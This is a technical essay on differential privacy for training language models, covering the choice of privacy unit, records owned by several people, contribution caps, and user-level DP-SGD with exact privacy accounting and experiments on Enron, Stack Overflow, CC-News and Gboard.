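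Facebook's release of data on shared web addresses is the best-known example of accepting less than user-level privacy. To let outside researchers study misinformation and elections, the company published counts of how many people viewed, clicked, liked or shared each address, broken down by their characteristics. The unit of privacy was one action by one user, but Facebook set the privacy parameter strictly enough to give the 99% of users with the fewest actions close to user-level protection. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, which came out of this project, calls action-level privacy a "principled compromise". It argues that such a release can be better than publishing nothing or publishing with less rigorous protection, and that the organisation should keep working towards user-level privacy. Facebook funded the paper and had retained four of its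 five authors as privacy advisers, though it had no editorial control.

This argument depends on the claim that user-level privacy was not feasible. Part of Facebook's difficulty was that the software available at the time expected one row per user, and the data came to more than a petabyte a day. Software is now less of an obstacle, since Plume routinely gives user-level guarantees on datasets with trillions of records. But people who take thousands of actions across thousands of addresses can still affect thousands of counts, and capping their contributions would discard much of what the researchers wanted to study.

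On a service with two billion users, the remaining 1% is 20 million people. The *Guidelines* accept that weaker protection for heavy users may be tolerable if most of them are bots, but not if they are the people who most need privacy. They also warn that the 99% figure is easy to distort. If a company with a million real users adds 99 million empty accounts, all the real users can fall outside the protected 99%.

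A careful data holder who chooses a unit weaker than the user would publish the noise estimate that led them to reject user-level privacy, along with the ε that a heavy user gets under the weaker unit. Without the noise estimate, outsiders can't tell whether the weaker unit was necessary or just convenient.

### Units in other deployments

O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter in a practitioners' handbook, warns that the unit in real deployments may not correspond to a person. This can matter a lot for phone keyboards. Google uses the device as the unit when it trains next-word prediction for Gboard. Each phone computes one model update from all the data it contributes, and the training software limits the size of that update. According to Apple's published overview, its system allows one report a day about emoji use, at ε = 4 per report. Over 30 days the bound reaches 120, so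 any protection over a month depends on Apple removing identifiers from the reports.

Two public lists make it easier to compare the units of privacy used in real deployments. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, separates deployments with a documented unit and parameters from those described only as using differential privacy. The registry described in OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* has a searchable column for the unit and the parameters.

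Each resident should appear in the US census once, so the example-level and user-level guarantees coincide, and the Census Bureau could use one person's record as the unit for the population counts in its 2020 redistricting data. The Bureau won't need to choose a unit in 2030, because the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, bans added noise in all new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The 2020 figures will stay as they are, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Dwork (2026) argues in *An American privacy emergency* that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both.

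## Records that concern several people or have no known owner

A user-level guarantee needs a rule that assigns every record to a user. The rule is simple for a census because each record describes one resident, and much privacy software treats other data the same way. *Qrlew* (Grislain, Roussel and de Sainte Agathe, 2023) describes a tool that rewrites database queries to make their results private and requires the data holder to assign exactly one privacy unit to each row. Ding and colleagues also assume that each record belongs to one user, and they leave joint ownership to future work. An email doesn't fit this assumption because it has a sender and at least one recipient, and it may contain somebody else's secrets.

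Suppose Ana's phone number appears in six messages in a training set. She posts it in a group chat with Ben and Carla, who both repeat it there. Dan sends it to her privately to check it. Eva and Fay each send it to someone else, in conversations that don't include Ana. The table shows how many copies one step between neighbouring datasets can remove and how many steps it takes to remove all six. It also shows how sure an observer who starts at 50% could become that the number was in the data, for ε = 1 and ignoring δ.

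| Unit of privacy | Copies one step can remove | Steps to remove all six | Ceiling from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Everything one person wrote | 1 | 6 | 99.8% |
| One conversation | 3 | 4 | 98% |
| Everything one person wrote or received | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| The phone number itself | 6 | 1 | 73% |

User-level privacy usually covers what a person wrote. It would protect this number if Ana had posted all fifty copies herself, but she didn't, so it protects the number no better than example-level privacy does.

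Treating each account as a user has the same weakness as treating each device as a user, because the bound grows with the number of accounts Ana has. Merging accounts that share a payment card or a verified phone number helps, but it misses the accounts she has deliberately kept separate, which may be the ones she most wants to protect.

### Emails with more than one user

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, define a user-level guarantee for examples that concern several people. Each example has a content x_i and a set e_i of users, so a dataset is a list

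D = ((x₁, e₁), …, (x_m, e_m))

For an email, x_i is the text, and e_i can contain the sender and every recipient. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same sets e₁, …, e_m and there is some user u such that x_i = x′_i whenever u is not in e_i. For example, if u is Ana, the text of every email she sent or received may change arbitrarily, while the other emails and the list of who is on each email stay the same. Ganesh and colleagues call this fixed-graph differential privacy, because the pattern of who shares emails with whom is a kind of graph, and it is the same in both datasets. If each set contains only the sender, the definition becomes ordinary user-level privacy with the number of messages held fixed.

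The guarantee covers what Ana and her correspondents wrote to each other, but not the fact that she exchanged emails with a cancer clinic. A stricter definition, node privacy, would cover that fact too, because its neighbouring datasets differ by the removal of one person and every email that involves them.

Node privacy is much harder to achieve because removing one person can change which of the other people's emails the software keeps. Suppose the software goes through five emails in order and keeps at most two per person. The emails are between Ana and Ben, Ben and Dan, Carla and Ben, Dan and Carla, and finally Ana, Ben and Carla. It keeps the first two, skips Carla–Ben because Ben has reached his limit, keeps Dan–Carla, and skips the last for the same reason. Without Dan, it would have kept Ana–Ben and Carla–Ben. Removing Dan therefore takes away two emails and adds one that doesn't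 involve him, and in a large dataset such changes can cause others.

Under the fixed-graph definition this can't happen. The software selects emails based only on who is on them, so it makes the same selection from both neighbouring datasets, and at most k of the selected emails differ. Ganesh and colleagues think it quite unlikely that anyone could exploit the gap between the two definitions on realistic data, but leave the question open. The data holder still has to keep the pattern of contacts confidential.

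### Keeping at most k records per person

When each record has one owner, each user's limit can be applied separately. But an email with four people on it counts toward all four of their limits. Finding the largest set of emails that respects everyone's limit is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds. This is true even when each person is limited to one email and no email has more than three people on it.

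Ganesh and colleagues instead use a greedy method that sorts the examples by number of users, goes through them once, and keeps each example unless one of its users has already reached the limit. They tested it on the abstracts of about 1.7 million scientific papers, treating each author as a user, and fine-tuned a very small language model on the selected abstracts.

At a limit of three papers per author, the greedy method kept 475,831 abstracts, about 28% of the total. An exact solver kept only 1.3% more, so most of the data loss came from the limit itself rather than the greedy method. The solver couldn't finish for higher limits. Greedy selection needed at most 1.25% more noise than the exact solution.

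Allowing repeats recovered some of the loss. After the first pass, the software can add second and third copies of papers whose authors are still under the limit. Every copy counts towards the limit, so the guarantee is unchanged. This raised the selection to 651,409 examples and improved the model at every ε and every limit tested, because a larger training set needs less noise. The exact solver kept even more examples, but it repeated single-author papers so often that only 231,429 were distinct, and the model did worse.

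The greedy method favours papers with few authors, since they take up fewer places. To measure how much this hurts the model, Ganesh and colleagues trained with the same noise on a random selection of the same size, which ignores the limit and so has no equivalent guarantee. The random selection improved results by about as much as raising ε by a factor of √2 or more. Papers with many authors were more useful for training, but reserving places for them never improved results on this dataset, because the smaller selection needed more noise. On email, the greedy method would tend to drop messages to long mailing lists first.

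These experiments compare methods and don't demonstrate a well-protected model. They used ε values from 4 to 64, and the privacy accounting assumed larger batches than those used in training, a common research practice for approximating results that would need more computing power.

The greedy method handles records one after another, which is too slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) presents a parallel method. In each round, every user below the limit proposes as many of their records as they can still contribute, and the algorithm keeps a record only if all its owners proposed it.

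The other obstacle affects a variant of DP-SGD that correlates the noise between steps so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. This variant usually gives better results than plain DP-SGD under example-level privacy, but it did worse on the paper abstracts because no known analysis let it benefit from random sampling when examples have several users. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) provides such an analysis. At each step, the software samples examples at random, then drops any that share a user with an example sampled in the previous b − 1 steps. Each person's data can then enter training at most once in any b consecutive steps, which makes the privacy loss practical to compute. With this sampling, correlated noise gave significantly better results on the same abstracts.

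### Stand-ins for the owner

Many datasets don't list the people each record concerns, so researchers use a proxy, such as the sender of an email, the book a passage comes from, or the web domain that published a page. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), for example, attributes each Enron email to a single user.

Treating the sender as the owner ignores the recipients and anyone the email discusses. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an Enron employee who emailed a colleague the social security number of his wife, who didn't work for the company, to arrange insurance. Sender-level privacy covers her number as long as only her husband sends it, but if the colleague forwards it to the insurer, two senders have sent it and the privacy bound doubles. Attributing emails to recipients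 as well would fix this case, since the colleague is on both emails.

Treating each book as the privacy unit gives weaker protection to an author with several books in the dataset, because each book is protected separately. People described in a book can also be less protected, since they may appear in other authors' books too.

A web domain can be too small or too large a unit of privacy. If thirty news sites print the same agency story about Ana, the story belongs to thirty units, and a guarantee of ε = 2 per domain becomes a bound of ε = 60 for the story. But a forum with a million members is a single unit, so its members get strong protection, while a limit of 100 passages per domain discards almost everything they wrote.

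A database row can also concern several people. Qrlew finds the owner of a row by following links between tables, for instance from an item to an order and from the order to a customer. If the customer sent the item to Ana as a present, the row may reveal more about Ana's tastes than the customer's, but under the guarantee it counts as the customer's data.

A data holder can check a proxy by sampling phone numbers or unusual names and counting how many units each one appears in. If most appear in one unit and a few appear in forty, the stated ε describes how well most people are protected but gives little information about the rest.

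### Text without a clear owner

Brown and colleagues argue that no choice of unit fully solves this problem for ordinary text, because people use language to share information. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's question, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it. Removing the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, which is roughly what the definition by Ganesh and colleagues does, still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

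Differential privacy could cover a divorce by treating everyone who mentioned it as a group, but the bound weakens as the group grows, and a secret can be known to many people. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. Even at ε = 0.1 per journalist, the bound for a fact that 300 of them wrote about is ε = 30. Brown and colleagues also note that it is usually impossible to tell which person a piece of information in a web scrape belongs to.

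Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the general public, and fine-tune on private text only if the resulting model serves just the person the text came from. This avoids choosing a unit of privacy, but judging whether text was meant for the public is about as hard. Fay may have put Ana's number on a public web page, and the page doesn't show whether Ana agreed. Brown and colleagues admit that such text remains difficult to separate from text meant for the public. They also accept that training with differential privacy is better for users than training the same model without it.

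### Protecting a named secret

They think the ideal would be "secret-level" differential privacy, where neighbouring datasets differ in every mention of one secret. They doubt that anyone could achieve it, because somebody would have to say where each secret begins and ends. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, take up a related idea in a case where that seems more feasible, a trading company that wants to train a code-completion model on its own code without letting every employee extract every team's trading algorithms.

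The company supplies a list of secrets and marks which examples contain each one. Two datasets differ in secret j if they are identical except for the information about j in the examples marked with j. The company also sets two probabilities, p and r, for each secret. If an attacker's chance of guessing the secret before seeing the model is at most p, the chance afterward must be at most r.

Because this method limits only reconstruction, it can use much less noise than ordinary differential privacy with a small ε. In the experiments, p was 10⁻¹⁰, about the chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number, and r was at most 10⁻³. When δ is 0, a guarantee of ε keeps r below e^ε · p, so an ε of about 16 would be enough. But an ε of 16 barely limits what an observer can learn about whether Ana has a certain disease, because a guess between two answers already has a 50% chance of being right.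 The method therefore suits passwords, account numbers and source code much better than diagnoses. To protect diagnoses, the company would have to set r close to one half and add far more noise.

Secrets that appear often need more noise, so the software limits their appearances. It solves a linear program that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, caps the combined weight of the examples containing each secret, and maximizes the total weight. During training, it samples examples in proportion to their weights. Compared with training on all the data, this weighting reduced the noise by a factor of about 8 and the model's test loss by about 7.5%.

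No company publishes a dataset of real secrets, so the researchers used 100,000 fairly rare words from paper abstracts as stand-ins, each appearing in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. A program can find every occurrence of a word, so the experiment doesn't test how well anyone can find real secrets. The researchers call defining the secrets and finding the examples that contain them "perhaps the most challenging part" of using the method. For code, they suggest tracking which files import a secret library and which employees worked on it.

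If someone spells out Ana's phone number in words and the search looks for digits, the guarantee doesn't cover that copy. The list of secrets and the marks also count as public, so the guarantee doesn't hide that a secret exists or which examples contain it. And a company that can reliably find every copy of a phone number could delete them instead. The method is more useful when the secret is part of text that the model needs to learn from, as a trading algorithm is.

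### What other people's records reveal

Even if every record has exactly one owner, one person's record can reveal another person's secret. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this objection to differential privacy in 2011. Suppose Ana and her four siblings either all have an inherited condition or all lack it. Her siblings are patients at a clinic that has no data about Ana, and the clinic publishes a count of patients with the condition at ε = 1 per patient. The siblings' records can change the count by 4. An observer who knows all the other patients' records and starts 50% sure that Ana has the condition could become 98% sure.

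Mary, the smoker whose insurer learned that smoking causes cancer, was affected by a fact about people in general. Ana's case is more troubling because the observer learns something specific to her family. Some researchers concluded that differential privacy relies on an unstated assumption, either that people's records are independent or that the observer already knows every record but one.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, reply that it assumes neither, because it limits what a person's record causes rather than everything that goes along with it. Their example has Ada and her son Byron in a survey about a genetic disease. Let D₁ be Ada's entry and O the published output. Critics expect this condition to hold:

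Pr[O = o | D₁ = d] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | D₁ = d′]

It can fail, because learning that Ada's entry is positive makes it more likely that Byron's is too, and both entries affect the output. Tschantz and colleagues replace the observation with an intervention, written do(D₁ = d), which means setting Ada's entry to d by hand and leaving the rest of the world as it was:

Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d′)]

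Changing Ada's entry doesn't change Byron's genes or his entry. Tschantz and colleagues prove that limiting the effect of such a change on the output to ε, for every entry and every possible population, is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε and δ = 0. Changing Ada's actual genes could affect the output through both her entry and Byron's, so the effect could be as large as 2ε.

Both sides accept the mathematics, including that the first condition holds under either assumption, but they disagree about what a privacy guarantee should promise. Tschantz and colleagues borrow a distinction from Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, between secrets *from* you, which are the data you hand over, and secrets *about* you, which other people's data may reveal.

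I think the reply settles the matter for Ada when she decides whether to take part, since staying out would do little to stop people learning about her from Byron's entry. But the organisation that publishes the results also has to consider people like Ana, who never had a choice. If the relationships are known, the organisation can make the family the unit of privacy, which requires more noise. If they aren't, defenders of the original definition say that no method can rule out every such inference. If Ana had never posted her phone number, her own data would reveal nothing, but the bound for her five friends' copies would still be 5ε.

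## Training a model with a user-level guarantee

Suppose the hospital has decided which patient each advice message belongs to and wants to train a language model on the messages with the patient as the unit of privacy. It can use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of training data, and DP-SGD computes each adjustment differently.

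### One step of DP-SGD

In its example-level form, each step of DP-SGD has five parts.

1. Sample. The software puts each example into the batch with probability p, independently of the others. For a dataset of n examples, the expected batch size is B = pn.
2. Compute gradients. For each example z in the batch, it computes the gradient ∇f(θ, z), where θ is the current weights and f is the model's prediction error on z.
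3. Clip. It shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the rest alone.
4. Add noise. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update. It divides the result by B, multiplies it by a learning rate η, and subtracts it from the weights.

In one line, the new weights are

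θ − (η/B) · [ Σ clip(∇f(θ, z), C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

The software divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on who is in the data. If Ana's message made the batch one larger, dividing by the actual size would also shrink everyone else's contribution, and the noise would have to hide that change too.

Privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Random sampling keeps the total low, since most steps don't touch Ana's data and an observer can't tell which ones do. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) gives totals for a million units, with σ = 1 and δ of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If each step samples 1,000 units on average, ε is 1.28 after 1,000 steps and 2.44 after 100,000. If each step samples 10,000, ε is 3.06 and 32.38 after the same numbers of steps.

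### Cap each user, or sample whole users

As it stands, DP-SGD limits the influence of one message. There are two common ways to make it limit the influence of one patient.

Example-level sampling keeps the training loop and restricts the data:

1. Before training, choose at most k messages from each user at random and discard the rest.
2. Convert the user-level target (ε, δ) into a noise multiplier that is large enough to hide k messages.
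3. Run DP-SGD on the remaining messages, sampling and clipping them one at a time.

User-level sampling changes the loop. With N users, each step goes as follows:

1. Include each user with probability q, so that the expected number of users in the step is M = qN.
2. For each of these users, draw up to G of their messages and average the gradients.
3. Clip each user's average to length C.
4. Add the clipped averages together, add noise with standard deviation σC, divide by M and update the weights.

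Suppose a training step includes three of Ana's messages, whose gradients have lengths 4, 2 and 0.5, and the clipping norm C is 1. Example-level sampling clips each gradient separately, giving lengths 1, 1 and 0.5, so together they can change the sum by up to 2.5. User-level sampling first averages the three gradients, giving a vector of length at most about 2.2, then clips that average to length at most 1.

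If Ana wrote 300 messages and k is 10, example-level sampling uses the same 10 throughout training. User-level sampling draws a new sample of her messages each time it selects her, so over a long run the model can learn from all 300. Her influence on a step never exceeds C, regardless of how many messages are averaged, so raising G increases computing time without weakening the privacy guarantee.

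Example-level sampling is easier to set up, because a team that already has DP-SGD only needs to cap the data and change the noise. User-level sampling needs a data pipeline that can fetch messages by user. Example-level sampling also works better for emails with several owners, because the greedy selection method of Ganesh and colleagues can cap everyone's emails in advance. With user-level sampling, an email that Ana shares with Ben would also enter Ben's average, so removing Ana would change other people's contributions.

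### Counting how often a user lands in a batch

For user-level sampling, the hospital can choose σ with the standard calculation for DP-SGD, treating each user as one example. Choosing σ is harder for example-level sampling because the data contains up to k of Ana's messages. The simplest solution, which Chua and colleagues used, is to run DP-SGD with an example-level ε equal to the user-level ε divided by k and a much smaller δ, then apply the group privacy formula. Researchers call this approach black-box because it uses only the example-level ε and δ, not the details of the training loop.

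*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses the loop's structure to get an exact answer. The number of Ana's messages in each step's batch, X, follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability p. With k = 10 and p = 1%, X is 0 in 90.4% of steps, 1 in 9.1%, and 2 or more in 0.4%. All ten messages land in the same batch about once in 10²⁰ steps.

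Each clipped gradient has length at most C, so X messages can move the sum by at most XC. In the worst case, an observer who wants to know whether Ana took part has to tell apart two sequences of T numbers, one for each training step. If she did not take part, every number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If she did, each number comes from a normal distribution with mean X and the same standard deviation, with a new X drawn for each step. Call the distributions of the two sequences P and Q. For any ε, Ana's δ is

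δ(ε) = the largest value, over all sets S, of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) or Q(S) − e^ε · P(S)

This is the definition of differential privacy solved for δ. Charles and colleagues proved that the bound holds for any model and is the tightest possible without further assumptions. It is reached by a model with one weight, where all of Ana's messages push the weight in the same direction and nobody else's messages move it. If p = 1, every message is in every batch, so X always equals k and the bound reduces to the kμ rule for Gaussian noise.

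Charles and colleagues compared the exact and black-box calculations for 2,000 steps with p = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶. The exact ε grew almost in proportion to k, while the black-box ε grew exponentially. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the black-box calculation diverged once k was large enough, because the group privacy formula multiplies δ by an exponential factor. Keeping the user-level δ at 10⁻⁶ therefore requires a far smaller example-level δ, which raises the example-level ε and so makes the factor even larger.

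*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) reports that earlier analyses led people to add orders of magnitude more noise than they needed. The exact calculation takes a few lines of code with Google's open-source accounting library, which can also search for the smallest σ that meets a privacy target.

The exact result applies only to DP-SGD and assumes add/remove adjacency for whole users. Both methods need more noise under replacement adjacency. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that any example-level algorithm can run on capped data, including ones that generate synthetic text without training a model, but algorithms other than DP-SGD need their own analysis or the generic group privacy formula.

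### Which method needs less noise

With exact accounting, the comparison depends largely on how similar one user's messages are to each other. Suppose each step computes 1,024 gradients. Example-level sampling draws 1,024 single messages, while user-level sampling draws 64 users with 16 messages each. All gradients have length 1 before averaging, and the software sets C to the greatest length that will occur.

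If Ana's 16 gradients all point the same way, their average also has length 1. User-level sampling must then add noise with standard deviation σ_U and divide by 64, so the noise in the update has standard deviation σ_U/64. Example-level sampling divides by 1,024, so its noise has standard deviation σ_E/1,024, which is smaller if σ_E is less than 16 times σ_U. Charles and colleagues conjecture that this holds whenever both methods use all of each user's messages and sample at the same rate. They confirmed it numerically for many settings and proved a weaker version. Intuitively, user-level sampling includes all of Ana's messages at once or none of them, while example-level sampling spreads them over many steps, and one large exposure causes more privacy loss than several small ones.

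If a user's 16 gradients are at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/4. The software can then set C to 1/4 instead of 1, which cuts the noise from user-level sampling to a quarter. With this setting, user-level sampling adds less noise than example-level sampling if σ_E is more than 4 times σ_U. Gradients are closer to right angles for a person who writes about many subjects than for a patient who sends the same question every week.

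Charles and colleagues also tested the methods on a simple task, estimating an average from 256 artificial users with 16 records each. User-level sampling with one record per user did about as well as example-level sampling, or better, in every setting. Drawing more records per user helped when each user's records varied a lot, the computing budget was large, or ε was small.

### A comparison on GPT-2

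Chua and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. One dataset was 240,173 Enron emails, with each sender treated as a user. The emails were spread very unevenly among the senders. The other dataset was BookSum, which has 9,600 records from book summaries, with each book treated as a user.

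How they processed the emails affects what the guarantee means. They split each email to several people into one record per recipient, so a single message to ten people could use up a sender's whole cap. They also removed forwarded emails, which contain other people's text and complicate the accounting.

The table gives each model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

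| ε | Enron, example-level sampling | Enron, user-level sampling | BookSum, example-level sampling | BookSum, user-level sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.31 | 35.08 | 27.58 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.59 | 33.36 | 27.42 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.05 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User-level sampling did better in seven of the eight comparisons, each time by less than 1%. Tuning had a larger effect. At ε = 1 on Enron, adjusting the learning rate, batch size, clipping length and number of steps lowered the perplexity of user-level sampling from 34.01 to 33.36, an improvement nearly three times the gap between the methods. The clipping and noise used for privacy had a much larger effect than tuning. Without them, user-level sampling on Enron reached a perplexity of 18.64.

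The comparison also disadvantages example-level sampling, because Chua and colleagues used the black-box accounting and so added more noise than necessary. With exact accounting, the small lead for user-level sampling might shrink or disappear on these datasets. They also found example-level sampling more sensitive to the clipping length, which they attribute to individual gradients varying more than averaged ones.

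They also compared ways of choosing each user's records. With example-level sampling, choosing the longest emails worked best on Enron. With user-level sampling, the best method on both datasets was to join all of a user's text into one document and cut out a random passage each time. Such a passage can run across two emails without weakening the guarantee, because all of its text belongs to the same user.

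### Why a theoretically better method did not help

Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu published a more elaborate version of user-level sampling in 2024. In theory, it achieves the best possible trade-off between privacy and accuracy when all records are independent draws from one distribution. Liu also co-wrote the GPT-2 comparison, which tested whether the method would help in practice.

The method computes an average gradient for every user and uses a private test to check whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of each other. If they do, it drops the outliers and adds noise in proportion to τ instead of the clipping norm C. If they don't, it stops without producing a model. The method therefore helps only if the distances between users' average gradients are much smaller than the norms of those gradients.

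Chua and colleagues calculated that, for most settings, τ would have to be less than a tenth of C before the method needed less noise than ordinary user-level sampling. In their datasets, τ was about equal to C. The requirement is this strict partly because the noise formula includes an extra factor of √(8 · ln(e^ε · T/δ)), which is about 14 for 1,000 steps at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The method also uses half of its privacy budget on the test. The averages were much too far apart to meet the requirement because each user had at most 50 records and users wrote about different things.

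### A larger model and more users

Charles and colleagues used a model with 350 million parameters and described their experiments as the largest on user-level privacy at the time. They first trained it without differential privacy on public web text, after removing near-duplicates of the fine-tuning data and pages from the same web addresses. Otherwise, the model might have learned the fine-tuning data before private training began.

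They then fine-tuned it on two datasets. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users. CC-News, a collection of news articles, has about 660,000 training examples from 7,417 websites, and each website counts as one user. They gave both methods the same number of gradients per step, from 1,024 to 16,384, because computing time often limits real projects.

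On Stack Overflow, user-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest when ε was small and more computing power was available. Additional computing power helps example-level sampling only by reducing the relative noise, which has diminishing returns. User-level sampling can use it to sample more users or more examples per user, and the latter allows a smaller C. Both methods improved on the pre-trained model in every setting.

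The results for CC-News are less clear. Charles and colleagues wrote in 2024 that user-level sampling did better in many settings, especially with a lot of computing power or a small ε. In their 2025 post, which accompanies a later version of the paper, Ganesh and Charles say that example-level sampling did better on CC-News when ε was small or computing power was limited. The two accounts agree about computing power but contradict each other about ε, so I would not choose a method for a dataset of a few thousand users based on ε alone.

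Neither study's models have a privacy guarantee that a company could publish, because the experiments formed batches by shuffling the data while the privacy accounting assumed independent random sampling. Charles and colleagues say that this is reasonable for comparing algorithms but that nobody should use it to report a guarantee on sensitive data.

For CC-News, their accounting also assumed 74,170 websites, ten times as many users as the dataset has. The experiment therefore shows how well a model trained on 7,417 websites would do with the noise that 74,170 would need. If the accounting used the real number, each website would be ten times as likely to enter a given step, and the true ε would be much higher than the stated one. They repeated the experiment at ε = 4 with the real number of users and with a hundred times as many. Adding users helped example-level sampling more than user-level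 sampling, and the reverse was true of adding computing power.

### Choosing k

For example-level sampling, the cap that best balances lost data against added noise depends on ε, as these Enron perplexities from Chua and colleagues show. They come from random selection, before the final tuning.

| k | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.68 | 32.04 | 30.13 | 23.01 |
| 5 | 34.06 | 30.99 | 28.77 | 19.96 |
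| 10 | 35.28 | 31.50 | 28.51 | 19.53 |

A cap of 5 was best at ε = 1 and ε = 3, and a cap of 10 was best at ε = 8. On BookSum, the best cap was 2 at ε = 1 and ε = 3, 10 at ε = 8, and 50 for the model trained without noise.

Charles and colleagues recommend setting k to the median number of examples per user. The best values in their experiments were about 128 for Stack Overflow, where the median is 183, and 16 for CC-News, where the median is 16. The same caps worked well across different amounts of compute and values of ε. The hospital would have to estimate the median privately, which would add slightly to ε.

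Under the median rule, Stack Overflow (k = 128) keeps at most 44 million of its 135.8 million examples, and CC-News (k = 16) keeps less than a fifth. On Enron the median is 2, which gave the worst result of the three caps at every ε. Exact accounting would probably favour even higher caps, since it requires less noise when k is large. A cap of 2 leaves most senders with almost no data, so the rule seems safer when the typical user has at least a dozen records. A hospital that can do several trial runs could compare caps on public data similar to its own.

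Theory for simpler problems suggests that the cap should depend on the size of the output. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* derives the cap that minimises the worst-case error when publishing d averages with Laplace noise. It ranks users from most data to least and sets the cap at the amount held by the user in position 2d/ε, rounded up. At ε = 1, the cap for a single average is the second-heaviest user's total, so at most one user loses data. For 100 averages, it is the 200th-heaviest user's total. The formula does not extend to language models, which have millions of weights, but it explains why caps that suit a table of statistics are often too high for training.

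User-level sampling has a different trade-off because G does not affect the privacy guarantee. Chua and colleagues say that a larger G consistently helped, with diminishing returns, and recommend 10 for BookSum. In their Enron results, however, drawing 5 records per user was worse than drawing 2 at all three values of ε, and drawing 10 was best at two of them.

An important choice is how to divide a fixed number of gradients between users and examples per user. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, Charles and colleagues found it best to increase the number of users per step to 512, with one example from each, before taking a second example from any user. On the same dataset, 4,096 users with 64 examples each gave a better model than the 1,000 users with 256 examples each used in earlier work, for about the same amount of computation.

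One proposed procedure chooses the number of users and the number of examples per user for other datasets. It starts with a few users and one example each, then estimates how much the noise would fall from doubling either number. It doubles whichever reduces the noise more and repeats until the budget runs out. This came close to the best setting in the reported tests and avoids many trial runs. However, it measures the gradients of 128 real users, so a strict privacy claim would have to account for that step or use public data instead.

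### From phones to data centres

User-level sampling comes from federated learning, which trains one model on data held on many devices. In Gboard's training, for example, each phone sends back a single update to the model instead of its data. McMahan and colleagues clipped these updates and added noise to their average to obtain a user-level guarantee. They rejected converting an example-level guarantee into a user-level one because a phone user can type thousands of words, each of them an example, which would make ε prohibitively large.

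"Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models" reports training a next-word prediction model with user-level privacy on a public dataset of 763,430 users. The model was an LSTM, a type of neural network common before transformers. Without privacy, it picked the right next word 17.5% of the time after 4,120 rounds of training with 100 users each. The private model matched that accuracy with a guarantee of ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, but it needed 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users each, about 60 times as much computation. At ε = 2.0, accuracy fell to 16.3%. The paper calculates that the same training on 100 million users would have given ε = 1.2.

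Training on real phones can't follow this recipe exactly, because a phone joins only when it is charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. The server therefore can't sample users at random, and the privacy analysis can't assume random sampling. Google's Gboard keyboard instead uses the variant of DP-SGD that correlates the noise between steps, and limits how often each phone can contribute. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that Google launched its first keyboard model with a formal guarantee in 2022, for Spanish in Spain, at ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By early 2024 it had more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69.

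The models for Portuguese in Brazil and Spanish in Latin America had the lowest figure. The Brazilian model used more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone took part more than twice. Spain has fewer users, and its model reached ε = 3.42 after Google switched to a better method of correlating the noise.

Google has since moved most of the computation off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data to secure hardware on Google's servers. Only programs on a public list, fixed before the upload, can decrypt the data, so outsiders can inspect the code that adds the noise.

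Having all the data on the server before training begins also improves the privacy accounting, because the server can schedule the data evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, the old system could have used the same phone up to 8 times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new system spreads the 32.5 million uses over 11.8 million uploads, so it uses each phone at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

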